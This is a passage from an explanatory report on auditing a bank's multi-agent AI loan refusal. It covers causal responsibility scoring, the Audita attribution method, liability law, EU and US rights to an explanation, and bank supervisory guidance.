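The test produces too many causes when applied to omissions. If a doctor forgets to treat a patient, the omission is a cause of the patient's continued illness. But if 99 other doctors in the hospital could also have treated the patient, the test counts their inaction as a cause too. Similarly, another of the bank's agents might have been able to open the tax return, but only the checking agent had a duty to compare it with the income figure.

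### The Halpern–Pearl test

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, developed a test that handles these cases better. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on the event, either as things were or after the auditor has changed some of the other circumstances.
3. The cause includes nothing unnecessary. If the arsonist sneezed while dropping the match, the sneeze is not part of the cause.

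Under the second condition, the match and the lightning both count as causes. To see the effect of the match, the auditor imagines the same forest without lightning, where the fire depends entirely on the match.

Without a further limit, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because the bottle's breaking would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. The test therefore requires the event to produce the outcome even when the steps between them are kept as they actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still missed, the bottle would be whole, so his throw was not a cause.

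An auditor can apply this limit only with evidence of which action caused the outcome. For a team of agents, that evidence is often a record of when an agent received a message. If the fraud warning had reached the decision agent just after it proposed the refusal, only the order of the two events would show that the warning came too late to contribute.

For omissions, Halpern uses a later version of the test, which is limited to changes that would have left things at least as normal as they actually were. Whether something is normal can depend on how often it happens and on what a law, contract or convention requires. Normally, the assigned doctor treats the patient and the other 99 do not. In the same way, the bank's written duties identify the agent responsible for checking.

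Halpern acknowledges that this gives whoever applies the test a great deal of freedom, since they can rule out almost any cause by choosing a convenient definition of normal. The bank and its supplier could each describe the same refusal in a way that makes the other the cause. Replays can settle disagreements about how the agents would have behaved, but not about what they should have done.

### Scoring each contributor

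Being a cause is all or nothing. To distinguish between causes, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1:

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / number of changes needed
```

A cause's responsibility score is 1 divided by one more than the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, changing any one of the six winning votes reverses the result, so each of those six voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to change before one voter's choice matters, so each voter scores 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6.

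The table applies the formula to the actual loan and to a hypothetical case in which the fraud warning arrived and was enough by itself for a refusal.

| Event | As it happened | If the warning had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent drops the payslip | 1 | 1/2 |
| Checking agent makes no comparison | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fraud agent issues its warning | 0 | 1/2 |
| Loan officer signs the refusal | 1 | 1 |

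Correcting any one of the payslip, the comparison or the sign-off would have prevented the refusal, so each scores 1. The warning scores 0 because it never reached the decision agent.

In the imagined case, including the payslip would not have saved the application, because the warning would still have led to a refusal. The auditor has to both include the payslip and remove the warning to change the outcome, so the payslip's omission scores 1/2, as does the missing comparison. The warning also scores 1/2, since removing the warning alone would leave the wrong ratio in place. The officer still scores 1.

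The scores add up to 3 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so nobody can use them directly as shares of the damages. They also rest on the assumption that the same input always leads the team to the same result. In the replays of the loan case, the corrected list led to approval in 18 of 20 runs, so a score of 1 for the payslip is a slight simplification.

Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives. One halves the score for each additional change, so each voter in the 11–0 election would score 1/32 instead of 1/6. The loan's scores would be the same under both formulas. For long chains of backup causes, though, the exact number depends heavily on the formula, so an auditor should not give it much weight.

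Responsibility in this sense also ignores what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define degree of blame separately, as a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fired the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

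Suppose the bank's loan officers know that 2% of proposed refusals are based on a wrong income figure. An officer who signs a refusal without reading it then has a degree of blame of about 0.02 for wrongly refusing that applicant. But if the officer's job included comparing the payslips with the ratio, the officer should have known the figure was wrong, and the degree of blame rises to 1. According to Halpern, legal theories differ on whether to consider what people knew, what they should have known or what they learned afterwards.

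### Combining cause with duty

Audita, a system that Du and Chen published in August 2026, combines the degree of responsibility with the four parts of a negligence claim: duty, breach, causation and harm. It first discards every message that did not affect the outcome, such as the undelivered fraud warning. It then looks for the smallest combinations of changes that would have prevented the outcome, and confirms each one by replay before reporting it. Its findings for the loan might look like this:

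| | Checking agent | Income agent | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Compare the income figure with the tax return | Add up the income it receives | Sign or review the proposal, depending on the bank's rule |
| Breach | Yes, no comparison | None | None if the rule required only a signature |
| Causation | 1 | 1, marked as a relay | 1 |
| Harm | A refused loan | A refused loan | A refused loan |

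The income, policy and decision agents each have a score because the wrong figure passed through them on the way to the refusal, but Audita marks them as faithful relays that breached no duty.

Audita treats a contributor as culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped to cause the outcome. If an agent skipped a required review of a proposal that nobody used, it breached a duty but was not responsible for the outcome. A method that names only one culprit cannot report either this agent or the relay.

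### How well Audita performs

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team that solves school arithmetic problems. A planner sets up the work, three agents solve the problem, a fifth agent combines their answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier checks the result. The researchers introduced faults and measured each method's responsibility error, the distance between its scores and the correct ones.

| Method | Responsibility error |
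|---|---|
| A language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with the problems' correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita does not need the correct answers, which an auditor rarely has. Most of the difference in results comes from the duties. However, Du and Chen calculated the correct scores from the same definitions of duty and responsibility that Audita uses, and a model asked to name one culprit could not match those scores. The results are good evidence that Audita calculates its scores as intended, but not that a court or a refused applicant would find them fair.

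Nearly all the failures had joint causes. Du and Chen report a range of 95% to 98%, although their counts for the three sets of problems (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91% to 98%. The agent that combined the answers had a duty that, if fulfilled, would have prevented almost every failure, so it shared responsibility with the agent that made the original mistake. Any team with a checking agent, including the bank's, will tend to show this pattern.

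The researchers also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated accidents involving factory robots, with structures based mainly on 42 public accident records. Audita's scores were exactly right on the benchmark's main test structures. In 300 simulated accidents that no one had caused, it assigned no blame. Language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though their instructions offered "none" as an answer. In another test, a worker was hurt because someone had failed to order a halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers had listed whoever failed to order the halt as a candidate.

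The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and a current model might answer "none" more often. An auditor who uses a language model should still test it on some cases where no one was at fault, to see whether it says so.

None of the 42 accident records contained two causes that were each enough alone. Where several things had gone wrong, all of them were necessary for the accident. If decisions in banks and hospitals follow the same pattern, most contributors will score 1, and auditors will have to distinguish them mainly by the findings on breach.

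### What limits its verdicts

Audita has not been tested on bank or hospital files. Its advantage also depends on replay. On the saved logs of Who&When, a reduced version without replay found the agent at fault in 40.8% of cases, no better than language-model judges, which found it in 41% to 51%.

The experiments used open models with fixed versions, which allowed exact replay. Audita also assumes that all influence between agents passes through the record. Computing time roughly doubles with each additional candidate cause and reached 62 seconds for 14 candidates. An auditor examining a 60-step run would first have to use the dependency graph to shorten the list of candidates.

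Under these conditions, and if nobody steals the agents' signing keys, Du and Chen prove that manipulation by other participants cannot make Audita find an agent culpable if that agent's recorded conduct met its duties. When evidence is missing, Audita reports a range instead of a single score, so a culprit cannot be cleared unnoticed. For example, if the record no longer shows whether a second sufficient cause was present, the first cause might score anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

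Protecting honest agents in this way has a drawback, because an agent can follow every duty and still make a mistake that harms someone. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every harmful mistake. For some refusals, therefore, Audita will find a cause but nobody culpable.

The verdict also depends on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed the declared duties but not the facts, the finding of who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases. If the bank had never required a comparison with the tax return, the checking agent would not have breached any duty. A bank could therefore make its part in a refusal look innocent by writing weak duties. The auditor should ask whether the duties were adequate as well as whether the agents met them.

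### Who can be liable

Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that an AI agent has no legal personality, so liability has to fall on a person or an organisation. It adds that no court case seems to have addressed the question directly yet. For the loan, liability could fall on the bank, its staff or its suppliers, such as the developer of the document agent and the company that hosts the language model.

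The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, argues that existing law can handle such cases. Its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), appeared in July 2026. Courts do not have to follow it, and it does not apply to the American bank in the example, but it covers each possible defendant.

Assigning responsibility usually starts with the organisation that deploys the system. Some organisations have duties they cannot pass on, such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust is liable to the injured patient even if the developer was at fault, and can then claim a contribution from the developer. Such duties are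 rare, and the example does not show that a bank has one towards loan applicants.

An employer can be liable for wrongdoing by its staff. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this kind of liability requires another legal person to have committed the wrong, so an AI tool's conduct cannot create it. The bank could not be liable in this way for the document agent's omission, but it could be for an officer who carelessly approved the result.

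Contracts will usually decide how the bank and its suppliers divide the loss. Without a contract, a claimant normally has to prove negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. The maker of a general-purpose model is much less likely to owe one, because it can rarely foresee a particular use. The developer of the document agent is therefore more likely to be liable than the language model's maker. But if the bank sued that developer, a court might reduce the damages because the bank's own check had failed.

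English law can also deal with some joint causes that fail the but-for test. Mills & Reeve describe a "material contribution" doctrine, under which a wrongdoer can be liable for contributing to a harm that would have happened anyway. Mishcon de Reya describe a narrower version, in which no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. It is therefore unclear whether the doctrine would cover two suppliers whose agents each made an error serious enough to cause a refusal on its own.

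The taskforce expects that courts could draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records. If a bank has no audit record, for example, a court could count that in the applicant's favour.

### Whether teams of agents need new rules

In a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that liability rules written for single systems fail for teams of agents. Her main example is a coordinating agent that selects other companies' agents while it works. No human chose that combination, and the organisation that deployed the coordinator may not know which agents took part.

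She examines three established doctrines. Product liability rules cover manufacturers that build other firms' parts into a product, but they assume that someone chose the parts in advance. An employer's liability for its staff depends on authority to act, and the chain of authority breaks when one company's agent delegates to another's. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but the claimant has to prove what each contributed, which is nearly impossible without a record of the handoffs. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of three companies should pay when their agents caused the harm together.

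Defenders of existing law can point to several other routes. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies the analysis of principals and the agents who act for them to AI, starting from the US Restatements, which summarise the common law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that claimants could argue an agent was defective because it lacked safeguards or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. A court would then probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. The same argument could apply to a team whose design was faulty because it had no way to pass on fraud warnings.

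From December 2026, a new European Union product liability directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The directive would not help the refused applicant much, because it covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses.

Srinivasan's argument is strong for teams that assemble themselves from several companies' agents, but much weaker for the bank in the example, which set up its six agents itself. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. An organisation that governs every agent can control the whole team, but it loses that control when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, and on the open internet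 there may be no common authority.

According to A&O Shearman, even the taskforce accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous AI systems liable unless the law of negligence and other civil wrongs develops further. Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, interprets the same statement as meaning that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Both may be right if courts develop the law towards holding developers liable.

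### How to divide the loss

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among three rules. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. Under proportional fault, each company pays only for its own share of the loss. The third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

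In *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems*, Shaik (2026) proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm, who could have foreseen it and who knew about the system's limitations when others did not. In the loan case, the bank could have prevented the refusal by making sure the check ran. But if the document agent's developer knew that the agent sometimes dropped payslips and did not tell the bank, the developer should bear more of the loss.

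Joint and several liability suits the applicant best, because an applicant cannot find out which of six agents lost a payslip, let alone prove the developer's share of the blame. The bank can do both if it has kept a good audit record. The main drawback is that a company with a small part in the harm may have to pay for all of it if the others are insolvent or out of reach. A bank can reduce this risk by choosing suppliers that could pay their share and by contractually requiring them to keep their records and hand them over after a complaint.

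## Explaining the decision to the person it affects

Once the bank knows what caused the refusal and who was responsible, it must still explain the refusal to the applicant. An audit produces three documents from the same findings, each for a different reader.

| Document | Reader | Content in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reconstruction | Engineers and internal auditors | The dependency graph, the model versions and the results of the replays |
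| Reasons | The applicant | The figures the bank used, the error in them and the way to challenge the refusal |
| Supervisor's file | The authority that oversees the bank | How many other applications lost a payslip, why the check did not run and what the bank has changed |

The facts in the three documents have to match. If the reconstruction shows that the bank refused the application because a payslip was dropped, but the letter cites the applicant's debts, the bank is giving a reason it knows to be misleading.

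A US lender must send a refused applicant an adverse action notice that lists the specific main reasons. European law also gives people rights to an explanation in any sector. These would apply to the bank in the example only if it lent to people in the EU.

### The European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions made entirely by software if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. In its SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) interpreted this as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the decision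 and ask for a human to intervene.

Article 15 lets people request the personal data an organisation holds about them. After an automated decision of this kind, they can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The AI Act adds another right, which, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for credit assessment. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing, so the right still applies when a loan officer signs off on the decision.

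Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date (Holistic AI, *Article 113*). In practice, lenders will not have to comply until 2 December 2027, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them do not apply to Annex III until then. The European Commission acknowledged this when it proposed delaying those rules (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025). The exemption for systems already in use covers the whole Act, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex. A private lender whose team of agents is running before 2 December 2027 may therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, unless it changes the design significantly.

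Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86's practical impact may therefore be limited. Its impact may be greater for teams of agents, because most teams in finance prepare a decision that a person then approves, and the GDPR right is most open to dispute in such cases.

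The GDPR may change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early draft circulated among member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the changes are not yet law.

### When an earlier agent's output counts as the decision

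SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it to decide about a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have made a decision, and the bank generally would not know how the score had been calculated.

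A bank with a team of agents could argue, much as SCHUFA did, that the loan officer decides and the agents only prepare the decision. The judgment makes this argument risky, because if officers sign nearly every refusal that the decision agent proposes, a court could treat the proposal as the decision. The same could apply to the policy agent's ratio if a ratio above 40% almost always leads to a refusal. A bank can gauge this risk by counting how often its officers depart from the agents' proposals.

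The SCHUFA judgment concerned two separate companies, so applying it to agents inside one bank is an inference. The gap in protection is also smaller inside one bank, because the bank can get information from all its own agents. With outside suppliers, much depends on who controls the data. If a supplier runs the document agent only on the bank's instructions, the duty to explain would usually stay with the bank. A supplier that sells its own income assessments to many lenders is in much the same position as SCHUFA.

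### What the explanation has to contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with the content of an explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score indicating very good credit standing. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

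The CJEU ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain it. If the Austrian court confirmed that the two results differed, the agency would have to explain how it had arrived at the actual result.

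For a team of agents, the words "actually applied" matter most. The bank could not answer the applicant by describing how its six agents are supposed to work, because that description would include a comparison with the tax return that never happened. Sending the applicant the log would not be enough either.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year. The CJEU required less, suggesting that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. It also pointed out that people can use the ordinary right of access to check whether their data is correct. That right may be more useful to the loan applicant than any account of the agents' logic, because a copy of the document agent's list would show that the payslip was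 missing.

BEUC wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they decline to explain one. It also argues that an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the law, such as a lack of effective human oversight. The bank could do this by telling the applicant plainly whether anyone had checked the figures, without sending a technical report.

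### Writing the reasons

The bank's original letter might have given the reason as "Debts too high for income". That was the team's actual reason, but it doesn't show the applicant that the team used the wrong income figure. An applicant who pays $1,900 a month on debts would probably believe it and not complain.

After an audit, the bank can write better reasons in five steps.

1. Start from the causes that the auditor has tested, such as the dropped payslip, not from the decision agent's account.
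2. Keep only the causes that mattered. The missing comparison with the tax return belongs in the letter if its own replays also changed the outcome. The fraud warning does not, because it never reached the decision agent.
3. State the data the team used and the source of each figure.
4. Say what would have changed the result.
5. Name someone who can change the decision, and any outside body that takes complaints.

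If the replays confirmed both causes, the letter could read as follows.

> We refused your loan because we calculated that debt payments take up 42.2% of your monthly income, and our limit is 40%. Our calculation was wrong. Your payslips total $5,000 a month, but our software left out one for $500. It also failed to compare your income with your tax return, as it should have. A loan officer approved the refusal, but we have no record that the officer checked your payslips. With your full income, the figure is 38%, within our limit. When we repeated the assessment with all your payslips, the software recommended approval nearly every time. A different loan officer will review your whole application by [date]. If we refuse it again, we will tell you why. We enclose a list of the figures and documents we used. If anything is wrong or missing, please contact [name and number]. You can also complain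 to [authority].

The letter does not promise a loan, because the review may still turn up another reason to refuse. Someone other than the letter's writer should check each statement in it against the evidence.

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The applicant sent payslips for $5,000 | The document agent's full input |
| The software left out $500 | The document agent's output |
| It did not compare the income with the tax return | The checking agent's start and end markers and the complete list of its tool calls |
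| No record shows that the officer checked the payslips | The workstation's records, which do not include the documents opened |
| The correct figure is 38% | 1,900 / 5,000 |
| The software recommended approval nearly every time | 18 of 20 replays with the full list, against 1 of 20 placebo replays |

The bank's lawyers may not like such a frank admission, but a court could find the same error in the audit record.

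Running 40 replays before every refusal would be slow and expensive, and the bank does not need them to write the first letter. That letter could have listed the payslips the bank had counted, given the total of $4,500 and invited the applicant to send any that were missing. The applicant would probably have noticed the missing $500 at once, without an audit.

### Explanations that fit one agent but not the team

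A bank may prefer to generate its reasons automatically, for example by having a language model summarise the log in seconds. In the loan case, the $500 payslip isn't in the ordinary log, so even a perfect summary would give the high ratio as the reason. Better records help, but the summary will still be wrong if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. In the TraceElephant tests, a model with the complete inputs still usually picked the wrong step, and the language-model judges in Du and Chen's tests assigned blame even when nobody was at fault.

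The agents' own stated reasons can omit what led to an action, and even completely honest reasons may not help the applicant. The decision agent received a ratio of 42.2%, which is above the limit. If it honestly gives that as its reason for proposing a refusal, its account is correct but doesn't help the applicant, because the agent never knew about the payslip. Only the document agent could have mentioned the payslip, and only if it had noticed that it was left out.

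Feature-importance scores divide a result among the inputs that produced it. To calculate them for the policy agent's ratio, the bank could compare the applicant with an invented one who earns $5,000 and pays $1,500 on debts, a ratio of 30%. The scores then divide the difference of 12.2 percentage points between income and debts. Lowering the income to $4,500 adds 3.33 points if it happens first and 4.22 if the debts have already changed. Raising the debts to $1,900 adds 8.00 points if it happens first and 8.89 otherwise. The Shapley value, which also served to divide an effect among interacting steps, averages the two orders:

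```
income: (3.33 + 4.22) / 2 ≈ 3.8 points
debts:  (8.00 + 8.89) / 2 ≈ 8.4 points
```

The applicant would learn that their debts mattered more than twice as much as their income, although the debt figure was right and the income figure was wrong. The scores correctly describe the policy agent's calculation, but they cannot reflect the payslip, because the calculation never used it.

A counterfactual statement tells the person which different data would have led to a different result, as the CJEU suggested. For the policy agent, an income of $4,750 or debt payments of $1,800 would have been enough, since either gives a ratio of exactly 40%. Both figures are correct, but they would make poor advice because the applicant might look for extra work to reach an income they already exceed. If they then sent in a new payslip for $250, the document agent might drop that one too.

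The bank can test a counterfactual statement by changing the applicant's papers, rather than the number in the policy agent's formula, and running the whole team of agents again. Counterfactual statements tested this way are the most useful of these explanations because they tell the applicant what to correct or change.

### What the bank can withhold

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more because of trade secrets. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company cannot decide for itself whether trade secrets justify withholding information. It has to give the supervisory authority or a court the information it wants to protect, and the authority or court weighs the interests in each case. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret. A bank's contracts with its suppliers should therefore allow it to give their information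 to an authority. The letter above does not require this disclosure, because it contains nothing about the models' instructions or inner workings.

The same procedure applies to other people's data. An auditor may have compared the loan application with 200 others to see whether the software normally recorded the check. Those 200 records belong in the supervisor's file, and the applicant needs only the conclusion.

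Fraud controls are harder to explain safely, because explaining exactly what triggered a warning could help other fraudsters avoid triggering it. The GDPR allows national or EU law to restrict the right of access, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of people's rights intact.

In the loan case, the bank can leave the fraud warning out of its reasons without misleading anyone, because the warning played no part in the refusal. An applicant in the EU might still obtain the warning by requesting their data, since the right of access also covers assessments an organisation produced about a person. If the warning had contributed to the refusal, a letter that gave only the ratio would be misleading. The bank could then disclose that a security check had played a part and show the details only to an independent reviewer with the power to reverse the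 decision. Sometimes the law forbids the bank from disclosing even that a check played a part, for instance if the bank has reported a suspicion of money laundering.

### Whether tests and appeals protect people better

Banks should arguably spend less effort on explanations and more on testing outcomes and hearing appeals. A clear letter does not prevent the next wrong refusal, and many people will never act on one. Suppose that 2% of a bank's 10,000 refusals rest on a wrong income figure. If the bank recalculates 200 randomly chosen refusals from the original papers, it can expect to find about four errors without any applicant having to complain. The chance of finding none is less than 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). An appeal can also correct a refusal even if nobody knows which agent failed, as long as the reviewer starts from the payslips.

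But the sample would miss about 196 wrongly refused applicants. To find them without rechecking every refusal, the bank has to know what caused the errors, such as a version of the document agent that drops payslips. Appeals also depend on information. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." An applicant who has read only "Debts too high for income" has little reason to appeal, and a reviewer who starts from the $4,500 will confirm the refusal.

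EU law treats explanations and appeals as parts of the same protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their view and contest the decision. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, adds in a manual for companies that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

The case for tests and appeals is strongest when the alternative is elaborate accounts of how the agents reasoned, which are expensive and help applicants little. A bank with a small budget should first show applicants the figures it used, and give reviewers the original documents and the authority to overturn a refusal.

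## What bank supervisors and lending law require

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants the right to an explanation. Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, sets out what the lender must tell the applicant and how long it must keep the evidence.

### The refusal notice

The bank must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The bank must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach the required score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the bank considered, and a list of more than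 four is unlikely to be helpful.

Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, one of which is "Excessive obligations in relation to income". If the bank had ticked that box, its notice would probably have complied, because the team did consider the ratio of debts to income and a lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The rule therefore protects applicants much less from errors in the figures than from being given a false reason.

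The regulation excuses some mistakes in notices, including electronic errors, if the lender shows that they were unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. A bank that cannot tell whether its checking agent ran would struggle to show this.

For consumer loans, the bank must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This is much longer than the six-month minimum for logs in the EU's AI Act. The information used to evaluate the application presumably includes the document agent's list of payslips and the policy agent's ratio, but it is less clear whether it includes every message between agents. Applicants generally have five years to sue, so a bank that deletes everything after 25 months may have to defend a decision it can no longer reconstruct.

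### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, once had guidance on this subject. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex to supply them. In a second circular, which it also published in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders using AI may not tick reasons on the sample form unless those reasons accurately describe why they refused.

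The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the first to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn that month. But the circulars only interpreted Regulation B, and its text has not changed on this point. Under an appendix to the regulation, it is still not enough for lenders to tick the closest reason on the form if that was not the factor they used.

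The CFPB amended parts of Regulation B in 2026 but did not change the duty to give a refused consumer specific reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments that took effect on 21 July narrow the rules on discouraging applicants, restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and remove liability for neutral practices that have unequal effects. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) describes a second set of amendments, on small-business lending.

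### Which agent supplies the principal reason

The commentary on Regulation B predates teams of agents, but it covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. The reasons these lenders give for a refusal must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed, or from both parts if both contributed. By analogy, the principal reason for the loan refusal comes from the policy agent, which compared a ratio of 42.2% with a limit of 40%. The decision agent only turned that finding into a proposal. The dropped payslip explains why the ratio was wrong, but no agent used it as a reason to refuse.

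If a court treated the loan officer as the decision-maker, the bank would be in a weaker position. The reasons for a judgement must relate to what the person making it actually reviewed in the applicant's file, and the bank has no record of what the officer opened in those 12 seconds.

The fraud warning cannot have been a reason, because the decision agent never received it. To prove that the ratio was the principal reason, the bank can replay the decision agent's step with the ratio set to 35% and everything else unchanged, and run placebo replays for comparison.

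The bank can do this for a sample of refusals instead of all of them. For example, it could replay 100 refusals that cite the ratio, running each one several times with a lower figure. If 15 of the applicants were still refused nearly every time, the ratio was probably not the only reason for their refusals. Regulation B does not let a lender leave out a principal reason, so the bank would have to check whether those 15 notices were incomplete.

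### Guidance that leaves agents out

From 2011, US supervisors examined banks' models under guidance known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to document their models and have them tested by people who had not built them. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

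The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) places generative and agentic AI outside the scope of the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. It therefore does not cover any of the six agents in the loan example or the division of $1,900 by $4,500, but it would cover a conventional credit score in the same file.

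The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and even where it applies, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The three agencies said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

### What examiners may ask

The OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI, including its use in lending, in every routine bank examination, according to Tolomia (2026), which cites a Reuters report. The agencies have mostly been gathering facts and have not ordered banks to adopt particular practices.

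In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that does cover agents, Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term comes from an executive order and is misleading, because the OCC uses it for everything previously called AI, not only for systems that surpass humans. The framework has 16 components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises most of them, and the right-hand column below applies some of them to the loan.

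| Component | What examiners may consider | A question the loan file raises |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | What an agent is designed to do, which data it may use and when a person must review its work | Did the bank write down that the checking agent has to open the tax return? |
| Risk classification | Consequences, reversibility, autonomy, explainability and dependence on other systems | Did the bank assess the whole team, or only each agent? |
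| Human control | Whether the level of review suits the consequences and the number of decisions | How many proposals does an officer sign in an hour? |
| Data governance | The quality and origin of data, including data the system creates | Can the bank trace the $4,500 back to individual payslips? |
| Performance monitoring | Average performance and rare events that could do serious harm | How often does the document agent drop a payslip? |
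| Accountability | A complete inventory and an owner for each use | Who at the bank answers for the team? |

The OCC groups two further components, "Documentation & Auditability" and "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", under assurance. They are meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls keep working. For the loan, an examiner would want to see records of the comparisons with the tax return, and signs that someone independent of the team's developers had looked at them. A written procedure requiring the comparisons would not be evidence that the control keeps working.

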